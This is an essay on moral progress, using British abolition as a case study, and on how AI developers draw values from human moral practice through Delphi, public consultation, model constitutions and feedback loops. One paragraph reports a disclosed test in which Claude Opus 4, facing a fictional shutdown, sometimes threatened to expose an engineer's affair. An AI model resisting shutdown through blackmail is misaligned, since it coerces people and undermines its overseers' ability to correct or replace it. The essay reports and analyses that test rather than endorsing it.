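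Yudkowsky's proposal has a similar weakness when it asks what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps a slave called Jim to escape, and feels guilty because he thinks he is robbing Jim's owner. He can't bring himself to turn Jim in, and blames this on his bad character. In a 1974 essay on the story, Jonathan Bennett saw Huck's sympathy as better than his moral principles. If Huck had been more the person he wished he were, he would have handed Jim over. Yudkowsky's proposal also asks what we would want if we knew more, and that might have saved Jim. But Huck already knew Jim well, and he lacked a reason to trust his sympathy over what his town had taught him.

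Including the captives among those who reflect would probably do more to correct the norm than giving the citizens more information, since captives would be unlikely to agree to their own slavery. But a society that doesn't regard them as full persons will see no reason to include them. So under both methods, whether anyone listens to the captives depends partly on how the citizens view them.

### British abolition as a test

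Elizabeth Anderson has studied how people came to condemn slavery and thinks that listening to the people it harmed was essential. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she asks how we can tell whether a change in norms is progress without assuming that the new norms are better. She recommends examining how the change came about. We have reason to call it progress if people learned something, either by reducing their biases or by trying a new way of living and seeing how it went.

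Anderson opens a lecture on the subject with the life of John Newton, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. Newton, who later wrote "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the early 1750s. He was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade, and came to regard it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it. He published an attack on the slave trade in 1788, more than thirty years after his last voyage. Yet he seems to have met the usual ideal conditions for moral reflection, since he had seen more of the trade than almost any philosopher, his religion required him to love his neighbour, and he had plenty of time to think.

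In a 2016 essay on abolition, Anderson concluded that powerful people don't really listen to claims from below as long as they can routinely impose their wishes. She thinks changing their minds takes contention, meaning active mass resistance to what they claim, and that the oppressed themselves have to take part. Anderson (2015) also doubts that arguments can achieve much on their own. She thinks appeals to the Golden Rule, like the ones Furman answered, did little to overcome the prejudices that slavery had produced.

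Britain abolished slavery after decades of contention. A small committee began campaigning against the slave trade in 1787. In 1792 Parliament received more than 500 petitions, and by then hundreds of thousands of people had stopped eating sugar grown by slaves. Olaudah Equiano, who had been a slave, toured the country with his autobiography. Parliament ended the British slave trade in 1807 but left slavery in place in the colonies. At the end of 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica revolted, and in 1833 Parliament passed an act to abolish slavery. The timing fits Anderson's account, though Parliament had also reformed its elections in 1832, which removed some of the slave owners' supporters from it.

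Members of the elite played a large part too. The Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters* describes how William Wilberforce, a politician in a circle of aristocratic evangelicals, brought the demand to abolish the slave trade to Parliament in the 1780s and kept pressing it until the opportunity came in 1807. Wilberforce owned no slaves, so the Quakers of Pennsylvania, many of whom did, are a more direct challenge to Anderson. In 1776, before any American state had abolished slavery, their governing meeting told members to free their slaves or leave.

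The Quakers, too, turned against slavery after a few members had spent decades confronting the rest, not through quiet reflection. In 1738 one of them, Benjamin Lay, ran a sword through a hollow book that hid a bladder of red juice, splashing the slaveholders sitting near him. But Lay and his allies were free white Quakers, so this case gives more support to Anderson's claim that contention matters than to her claim that it must come from the people a practice harms. Animals can't protest on their own behalf, so they would have very poor prospects if Anderson were right that victims always have to take part. Yet Cofnas (2019) notes in *A debunking explanation for moral progress* that people throughout the world have become more concerned about animals.

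Her idea of learning from new ways of living applies best to what happened after abolition. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) treats the free labour systems that replaced slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments. Defenders of slavery had predicted that freed people wouldn't work. In Jamaica, many freed people left the sugar estates to farm their own land, and sugar production fell. Planters took this as proof that they had been right, although the freed people were still working. The result of the experiment therefore depended on whether it was judged by how much sugar free workers produced or by how well they lived. Anderson argues that freed people's struggles over the terms of their work were critical in shaping how others understood freedom.

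Her test may assume the answer, because someone has to decide which influences count as biases. Both the enslaved and the owners had an interest in whether slavery was abolished. But we can use the test without assuming that the enslaved were right, as long as we accept that people who have heard from both sides are less likely to make a mistake that suits one of them, much as a jury does better when its members don't all share the same source of error. On that basis, British opinion in 1833 was better evidence about slavery than it was in 1733, although a society that has heard everyone can still be wrong.

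### Whether convergence is a sign of moral truth

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that the end of slavery belongs to a larger trend that supports moral realism. Over the centuries, societies around the world have become more liberal, by which he means that they increasingly treat people as moral equals, respect the dignity of individuals and oppose needless violence and coercion. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Every country has outlawed slavery. No country was a real democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half have since become democracies.

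Huemer thinks natural selection can't explain such rapid changes. Economics might explain the abolition of slavery, but women's suffrage and the decline of torture would each need a different explanation, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if these separate causes all led to change in the same direction. He thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are correct and that human beings have a limited ability to recognise this.

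On Huemer's account, nobody has to escape their upbringing completely. At any time a few people are slightly less biased than the rest, and they move their society a little closer to the truth. The next generation starts from there. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and later reformers extended toleration to atheists too. Huemer expects reformers to prevail because they tend to reason better than their opponents and to have more influence, as writers, professors or politicians. This description fits Wilberforce much better than the rebels in Jamaica.

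If Huemer is right, entrenchment is temporary, because small corrections add up even though reflection may preserve most of what each generation inherits. He also responds to the worry that a person condemns slavery only because of when she grew up. Most people believe that the earth is about 4.5 billion years old because their society's experts say so, and they still know it, because the experts had a reliable way of finding out. Similarly, he thinks, a person can learn from her culture that slavery is wrong if her culture reached that view by a reliable process.

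Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that the changes Huemer lists influenced one another, so it is no great coincidence that they happened together. Societies have also adopted similar technologies and economies, drawn lessons from the same history, and needed norms that let them cooperate across borders. People who have accepted equality on one subject may extend it to another just to be consistent. Hopster adds that people's choice of examples and their tendency to view history from a Western perspective make the trend look clearer than it is, though he agrees that there is something to explain.

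Cofnas offers a simpler explanation. Most people in an oppressive society dislike being abused and resist whenever they can, so their society becomes more liberal as they gain power. As life becomes safer and more prosperous, people also grow less used to violence and feel more sympathy for its victims. He argues that neither self-interest nor sympathy detects moral truths, and concludes that convergence by itself supports neither realism nor its rivals. *Testing Moral Progress* similarly claims that rising wealth explains changes in values better than moral learning does. It also questions whether values have converged at all, since they could have changed everywhere without becoming more alike.

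Suppose a reader thinks the liberal trend was 80% likely if people can detect independent moral truths. After reading Hopster and Cofnas, she thinks it was 60% likely even if they can't. The Bayes factor is 80/60, or about 1.3, so if she began 50% confident that people can detect such truths, the trend should raise her confidence to only about 57%. Huemer needs the trend to be unlikely if people can't detect such truths, and that is harder to defend the more ways there are to explain the trend without moral truths.

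The worldwide ban on slavery also reflects much less independent agreement than it seems to. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says that people in many civilisations questioned slavery, and that slaves sometimes attacked it, but that there was no lasting campaign against it until the British one. Abolition then spread from Britain to its empire and eventually to the rest of the world. If people had been bound to recognise slavery's injustice, we would expect several such campaigns to have started independently. So the laws of nearly two hundred countries are closer to Kelly's example of people copying one calculation than to separate discoveries.

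The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, who won their freedom in the 1790s and founded Haiti in 1804, are an important exception. Slaves also resisted in societies that had no contact with one another, and their resistance may be the most independent evidence there is. But it is clearer evidence that being a slave is terrible than that slavery is wrong, since some freed slaves in ancient Rome later owned slaves themselves.

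*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* concludes that a realist who appeals to convergence needs separate evidence that it came about for the right reasons. Anderson's approach is a way to look for that evidence. The British case provides some, because the public heard new testimony. But for people to turn against slavery on learning how much slaves suffered, they already had to believe that such suffering mattered. A realist can say that this belief is true, and Cofnas can say that we evolved to hold it, but we can't tell from the history of abolition which of them is right.

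### What abolitionists took from the morality they inherited

*Abolitionist Ideas*, a summary of a talk by the historian John Coffey, reports that a visitor to Britain around 1700 would have heard people call slavery a moral evil but would have met hardly anyone who wanted to abolish it. Ordinary moral practice therefore already included the judgement that slavery was bad. People saw slavery much as we might see the sadness of old age, as regrettable but impossible to change.

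Brown's work helps explain why that changed when it did. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with Asterisk, he says that the American Revolution and its aftermath created conditions in which a group could form in the late 1780s to campaign against the slave trade. The Revolution 250 Podcast's *Moral Capital* describes how the Revolution brought together latent ideas and feelings, and how abolition gave the British a way to restore their moral standing. Losing the war gave many people a reason to act on what they already half believed, without giving anyone a new reason to think slavery wrong.

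The abolitionists' most famous image showed a kneeling African in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" British Christians already professed that all men are brothers, and the campaigners asked them to apply that belief to people they had left out. In *Making Space for Justice*, Moody-Adams treats social movements as a source of moral inquiry and quotes the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought moral progress usually consists in extending old principles to excluded people and seldom in discovering new ones. Abolition fits that view well, since the campaigners took most of their premises from existing morality and broke with it over who was entitled to its protection and what that required of everyone else.

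A British person in 1700 already had the beliefs she needed to condemn the slave trade, which is some comfort to defenders of reflective equilibrium. But she could also have made her beliefs consistent by deciding that Africans weren't her brothers, as many people did. The fictional philosopher had the same choice when she noticed that captives could be guilty of murder. She was free to invent the category of wards because no captive was in a position to object.

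Abolition itself preserved part of the old view. Parliament had agreed that slavery was wrong, but the act of 1833 still compensated slave owners as if they had been entitled to their slaves. It set aside £20 million for the owners and nothing for the people they had owned. Most of those people had to go on working for their former owners, largely without pay, until 1838.

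## Choosing values for AI systems from human moral practice

A language model learns to continue text from the patterns in a vast amount of it, so it absorbs existing moral practice unless its developers intervene. A model trained on everything in print in Britain in 1700, when hardly anyone called for the abolition of slavery, would probably have reflected the views of the time on the subject. Today's models learn from our own writing in the same way. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares training data to legal precedent. A judge decides a new case by extending the pattern of earlier ones, and a model answers a new question by extending the patterns in its data.

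Most developers add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. This adds more moral practice, but from a much smaller group. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) found that human feedback had moved models' answers to opinion polls towards those of liberal, well-educated, high-income Americans.

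A rating records which answer someone preferred but not why. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that someone who puts her career ahead of her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. They add that in a record of a society's preferences, the rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary change of taste, because the record doesn't distinguish learning from drift.

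Developers who want more control over a model's values have several options, which rely on different assumptions about moral practice and moral truth.

| Approach | What it treats ordinary practice as | When it works well | What it might produce in a slave society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn from collected judgements | Mostly correct answers | People usually judge such cases correctly | Approval of slavery |
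| Ask the public for principles | A source of authority | Everyone affected has a fair say | The owners' principles, if slaves have no vote |
| Write principles and revise them | A starting point | The authors can recognise their own mistakes | Kinder owners or abolition, depending on the authors |
| Look for fair terms or appropriate conduct | Facts about what people will accept | People can live together well without agreeing on moral truth | A settlement among those with the power to object |

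### Learning from collected judgements

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a model that gives a moral judgement on a short written description of an act. Delphi answered "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. The researchers trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgements that earlier projects had collected from paid online workers.

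On examples it hadn't seen, Delphi matched the workers' answers 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when the researchers put some examples in its prompt, so part of the gap arose because it hadn't been shown how these workers answered. The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), reports that Delphi reached 86.9% after training on a thousandth of the examples. The ordinary text it had already learned from probably contained much of the pattern in the workers' answers.

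The 92.8% measures agreement with the workers, who were mostly educated white Americans, not accuracy about right and wrong. Suppose Delphi is equally likely to disagree with the workers whether they are right or wrong. On yes-or-no questions that the workers get right 90% of the time, Delphi would be right about 84% of the time (0.928 × 0.9 + 0.072 × 0.1). If a shared prejudice left the workers right only 30% of the time, Delphi would be right about 33% of the time, and imitating them perfectly would lower that to 30%.

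Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that the Delphi project turns description into prescription. The data record what certain people thought, but the outputs are phrased as instructions like "you shouldn't", so someone who wants advice is told to follow a common opinion. Talat and colleagues also objected that the project mixed moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi's output was "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon.

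Jiang and colleagues reply that they don't necessarily endorse the judgements in their data. They included social conventions on purpose, citing psychologists who deny that there is a coherent line between these and moral norms. This is a good defence of Delphi as a tool for predicting what people will think, which could help someone avoid offending her hosts. But other researchers soon used Delphi's predictions to steer software agents in text-based games, as Jiang and colleagues mention with approval. A prediction about what people would condemn becomes a prescription once it determines what a system does, whatever Delphi's makers intended.

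Delphi's designers chose to have it learn from examples partly because AI systems have trouble applying abstract rules to complicated situations, and partly to reduce the influence of their own values. They took inspiration from a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951, which looks for principles behind many people's judgements about cases. But Rawls wanted considered judgements, and many of those in Delphi's training data may not qualify. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way can pick up prejudices the workers share. They say such a model also needs principles imposed from above, as in reflective equilibrium, and that Delphi implements only half of that method.

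Someone might still hope that a model trained on easy cases could do better than people on hard ones. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, illustrate this with face recognition. Workers often can't say whose face is in a blurred photograph, but they can label clear photographs of the same people. A model trained on the clear photographs can identify the blurred ones more accurately than the workers. Machine learning researchers explain this kind of success with Condorcet's theorem, since combining many labels removes a lot of individual error.

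Schuster and Kilov don't think this works for moral controversies. A blurred photograph shows the same face as a clear one, and we can check whose it is, but a hard moral case is rarely a blurred version of an easy one. Everyone may agree that people should keep promises and help a stranger in danger, but that agreement doesn't show which matters more when someone can't do both. A model trained on the easy cases will produce some answer to the hard one, but we couldn't tell whether it had weighed the two duties correctly or just continued a pattern in the wording.

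### Asking the public

People can have a good political reason to accept an election result even if they think voters made the wrong choice. Schuster and Kilov distinguish this from our reason for following a surgeon's advice, which is that she is probably right. Public consultation might give people a political reason to accept a model's values even if it provides no evidence about moral truth.

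Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on statements about how an AI system should behave. Participants contributed 1,127 statements of their own and cast more than 38,000 votes. They fell into two groups based on their votes, and the researchers turned statements that both groups supported into principles. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

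They then used constitutional AI to train one model on the public's principles and another on principles Anthropic had written. In this technique, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit a list of principles, and later learns from a model's judgements about which of two answers fits them better. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics.

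The experiment showed that developers can train a usable model on principles from the public. It is weaker evidence about which principles are right, because the researchers deliberately selected statements that participants agreed on. They left out statements that set individual liberty against collective welfare, which divided the participants. The resulting principles resemble the moral claims that nearly everyone accepts, which tend to give little guidance on the cases people disagree about. The participants were also all American, though people in many countries use these models.

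In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a survey in which more than 1,000 people in several countries ranked possible answers to contentious requests and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found broad agreement. It changed the document in response to some of the disagreements but rejected other changes, including one that would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences. The company may have been right to refuse, since such content could help people manipulate voters. But because OpenAI decided which results to accept, people who disagreed with its decisions had little reason to go along with them. This kind of consultation is therefore more useful for finding mistakes than for giving a company authority.

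Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to find out which changes in values people regard as improvements. *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024) reports their trial with 500 Americans. A chatbot asked participants how a model should respond to difficult requests, such as one for advice about abortion, and helped them put into words the values behind their answers. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. About 89% thought the outcome was fair, even if their own value wasn't judged the wisest.

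This separates learning from drift, which a record of preferences can't do. But the participants decide what counts as learning, so their shared mistakes can affect that decision too. The citizens of the imaginary slave society might well have agreed that their philosopher became wiser when she invented the category of wards.

### Written principles that developers can revise

Developers also write down the values they want their AI systems to have. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it describes as unfinished and expects to revise. The company uses words such as "good" and "ethical" to mean "whatever these words normally mean", and leaves open what that is. It says ethics might be objective, depend on culture, or be confused, and argues that people can try to be good without settling the matter first.

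Anthropic's request relies modestly on moral language. If ordinary moral words refer to something definite, Anthropic has asked for that thing without having to describe it. If they don't, the request is less clear than it looks, and training will determine what the words leave open.

Under the constitution, Claude should approach moral questions with the humility appropriate to open questions in science, spread its confidence over several views, and adjust principles and intuitions to each other, which is close to reflective equilibrium. Claude may reach unusual conclusions in discussion, but when it acts it should follow norms that most people share, such as keeping commitments and not lying to or exploiting others. If its reasoning leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with these norms, it should take that as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, even if every step looks valid.

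Moore used similar reasoning when he trusted his truisms more than any philosophical premise that would overturn them. This reasoning seems wise for a system that talks to millions of people, some of whom will try to argue it into doing harm. It would have been less attractive in a society whose shared norms included returning runaway slaves. Anthropic's list of norms includes opposition to exploitation and abuse, which an abolitionist could have appealed to, but somebody still has to decide what counts as exploitation. The constitution allows a model to try to persuade people that a norm is mistaken. Under the constitution, Claude should also prioritize not undermining human oversight for now, partly because training might have given it bad values that nobody has noticed.

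OpenAI's Model Spec gives its models less responsibility for moral judgement. The versions published in 2025 instruct them to describe the main views on a contested moral question without taking sides, but to state clearly that plain violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. Models may consider what would benefit humanity when they interpret their instructions, but shouldn't set out to benefit humanity unless someone tells them to. This reduces the harm a model could do by acting on a mistaken moral theory. It also means that a model's answer depends heavily on whether a question is classed as contested or settled, and in 1700 most people in Britain would have classed the abolition of slavery as contested.

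Brophy (2025) argues in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* that developers have arrived at something like wide reflective equilibrium without intending to. He matches parts of their practice to parts of the method as follows.

| Wide reflective equilibrium | Model training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered moral reactions | The mass of text a model first learns from |
| Considered judgements | Ratings by people, and example answers that developers have selected |
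| Principles | The written constitution, the goals used in training, and the habits a model acquires |
| Background theories | Ethical theory, law and science, along with constitutions and other instructions |
| Mutual adjustment | Repeated testing, criticism and retraining |

Brophy compares red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, to the search for counterexamples. The woman who thought about lying gave up her first principle when she imagined a murderer at the door, and developers may likewise change a rule when a tester finds a request where the rule gives a terrible answer. He thinks the method could help justify a model's values as well as describe how the model got them. He says developers now mostly ask whether a model's answers match what people expect. He thinks they should examine whether the process that produced the answers filters out poor judgements and allows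 every part to be revised.

The comparison is useful but inexact in several ways. Reflective equilibrium requires principles to change when they conflict with firm judgements, and Brophy observes that the constitutions of the time stayed fixed while a model trained on them. Anthropic has since replaced the constitution he discussed, so its principles do change, but the company's staff decide how. Brophy accepts that the designers do the real reflecting, and that a model's outputs aren't beliefs it has come to endorse. He also notes that developers mainly want acceptable behaviour, whereas someone using reflective equilibrium wants to know what she is justified in believing.

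In matching the parts, he counts a constitution as both a set of principles and a background theory. This conflicts with Daniels's independence constraint, a problem he doesn't discuss. If a company writes a constitution and then uses it to assess whether the model's principles are sound, agreement between the two adds no support for those principles. Ratings don't fit the role of considered judgements very well either. A rater may be in a hurry, know little about the subject, or prefer an answer because it flatters her.

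Brophy's main example of failure comes from a test that Anthropic disclosed in May 2025. In a fictional scenario where the company was about to shut down Claude Opus 4, the model sometimes threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. He interprets this as a loss of equilibrium between the model's principles and its judgements under pressure. But a person can consistently believe that blackmail is wrong and still commit it, so making a model's moral statements fit together may do little to make it act on them. If the statements already fit a mistaken norm, the process also faces the common objection that reflective equilibrium preserves the views it starts with.

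### Setting moral truth aside

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. In his view, even if someone had found that theory, other people would reasonably disagree, and imposing it on them would be a form of domination. The principles might be ideas that many traditions already share (such as human rights), ones people would choose without knowing their own place in society, or the outcome of a democratic process.

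This suits a company whose products affect people who have never agreed on religion or politics. However, fairness is a moral idea too, and people disagree about what it requires. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, recalls that the economist John Harsanyi also imagined people choosing principles without knowing who they would be. Harsanyi assumed they had an equal chance of being anyone and would maximise their expected welfare, which led him to utilitarianism. Rawls thought they would protect basic liberties and then give priority to the worst off. So a developer who adopts the device still has to choose between rival accounts of fairness.

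Neuman suggests that language models might offer a different way to reach impartiality. They have no class, race or childhood, but they have learned from the writing of people in many different positions. He is cautious, because the writing doesn't represent everyone equally and training rewards calm, inclusive language. A model's moderate answer may sound like a fair settlement when it only hides a disagreement. Neuman treats people's preferences as evidence about which values a model should have, but not as the final standard, since a discriminatory policy can be very popular.

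Joel Leibo and colleagues move further from moral truth in *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They think people usually decide how to act by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this, and that communities maintain the answers by approving or disapproving of what others do. Jokes that are fine among friends may be inappropriate at a funeral. In their view, a model should likewise adapt to its setting. In a 2025 follow-up paper, Leibo and several co-authors rejected the assumption that rational people would converge on one morality under ideal conditions. They recommend letting communities adapt models to their own norms, spreading authority over many institutions, and focusing on how people with lasting disagreements can avoid serious conflict.

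This theory explains much of everyday moral practice without needing the convergence that other theories have struggled to defend. Its weakness is that a community can consider a norm appropriate even when the norm is terrible. When Huckleberry Finn wondered what someone like him should do in a situation like his, his town's answer was to return Jim to slavery. Leibo and his colleagues can point out that communities contain dissenters, and that norms change when people begin to disapprove of different things. But their theory gives no grounds for calling such a change an improvement, so it can't alone support the claim that the abolitionists were right and didn't merely win.

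Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, has long worried about building a false theory of ethics into AI systems. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), he compares the problem to cryptography, where experts warn programmers not to invent their own ciphers because inventors often can't see the flaws that others will use to break them. Philosophical theories are even harder to test, and confident people have disagreed about the nature of morality for centuries. If someone designs a powerful system around her favourite theory and it is wrong, there may be no later chance to correct the mistake.

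Dai's warning applies to developers who reject moral truth as well as to those who think they have found it. If there is a moral truth, a system designed on the assumption that there isn't might never help anyone discover it. Supporters of coherent extrapolated volition also risk relying on a false theory if they treat its result as what is right, though Yudkowsky himself didn't. The warning applies less to Gabriel's proposal, since he doesn't deny that there is a moral truth, and a moral realist can accept fair rules as a way to live with people who haven't found it.

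Leaving the question open doesn't guarantee that ordinary people will answer it well. In *Morality Is Scary* (2021), Dai argued that AI researchers overestimate how many people want to correct their moral beliefs by reasoning. He thinks many use morality to compete for status within their group, which can drive a group's values to extremes. A developer who takes both worries seriously can't simply rely on the public to answer the question, but she also has no theory she can safely use instead. The most she can do is avoid choices that would be hard to reverse, which requires that a model's users remain able to notice its mistakes.

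### When people learn from models that learned from people

Models can influence the moral practice that later models learn from. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found that people who wrote about social media with an assistant that favoured one side tended to move towards that side, in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards. Some of what people write with such help will end up in later training data, and so will their ratings.

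*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. In the model, a group of people try to estimate some quantity. Each person takes their own repeated measurements, which contain random errors, and also consults the same AI system. The system combines everyone's current beliefs, multiplying the reported precision of each by a factor $\lambda_1$, and each person multiplies the precision of the system's answer by a factor $\lambda_2$. A factor of 1 means treating a belief as exactly as precise as reported, and a factor of 0.1 means treating it as a tenth as precise. People treat the system's answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told it.

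Suppose one person obtains one unit of evidence. The system counts it as $\lambda_1$ units and passes it on to everyone, and each person counts what she hears as $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ units. If $N$ is the number of people plus the one AI system, the group now has

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

extra units of apparent evidence, though nobody has measured anything new. With 100 people and both factors at 0.05, this comes to 0.25, and the echo dies away. With both factors at 0.2, it comes to 4, then 16 after another round, then 64. Fresh measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they can't keep up with an echo that multiplies. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the expression is above 1, the group has no chance of converging on the correct value. It becomes very confident in a wrong one, determined largely by early errors. Below 1, it converges on the truth.

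A group of 100 people reaches the threshold when both factors are 0.1, which seems a low level of trust. But Qiu and colleagues caution that the condition doesn't automatically hold for larger groups, because people give less weight to each member of a crowd than to each of a few friends. They also mention influences the formula leaves out, such as people checking facts and AI systems learning from sources other than human opinion.

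The formula assumes that each person has a private source of moral evidence that is right on average, which defenders of moral intuition have struggled to show. If everyone's evidence shared a bias, the group would settle on a mistake even without an AI system. So the result is mainly a warning for people who think ordinary moral judgement is reliable. They might be right about it today, but it could still become poor evidence once people form their judgements with the help of models trained on it.

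Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people with opinions on four controversial subjects, such as whether population decline is good for the young. They repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised their views. On all four subjects, their opinions converged near one end of the range. This shows how the process could work in ordinary language, but it is weak evidence about people. The researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new facts. They also used the same model for every part, so some of the convergence may come from that model's tendencies.

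Their evidence from real users comes from about 838,000 conversations with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over roughly a year. They identified concepts related to morality, politics or religion in people's messages, and measured how varied these were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. They could test three dates on which a newer version of a model replaced an older one, and on their main measure the trend turned downwards at each. When they followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between them, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

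Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why variety dropped when it did. Other things may have changed at about the same time, and they recommend randomised experiments. They also measured variety in what users discuss, whereas they fear a loss of variety in what users believe. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate may use the same concepts, so users could become less varied in what they discuss without agreeing more. They could also come to agree while discussing a wider range of subjects.

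The loop needn't lead everyone to the same view. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) raises the worry that AI can shift the opinion of a whole group, but *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) raises the possibility of divergence. If conservatives and progressives choose different models, and each model learns from its own users, each side could hear its own opinions repeated with added authority. Qiu and colleagues expect something similar if companies adapt models to individual users, which would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

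In either case, the number of people who hold a moral view would become a worse guide to how much evidence supports it. A million people who ask the same model whether a promise obtained by fraud is binding could be like Kelly's copyists, and a developer who then surveyed them would partly be consulting the model. She could reduce the problem by recording what people think before they see a model's answer, and by keeping older judgements separate from newer ones. That would preserve some independence between people and models, though the people would still share any errors they had learned from one another.
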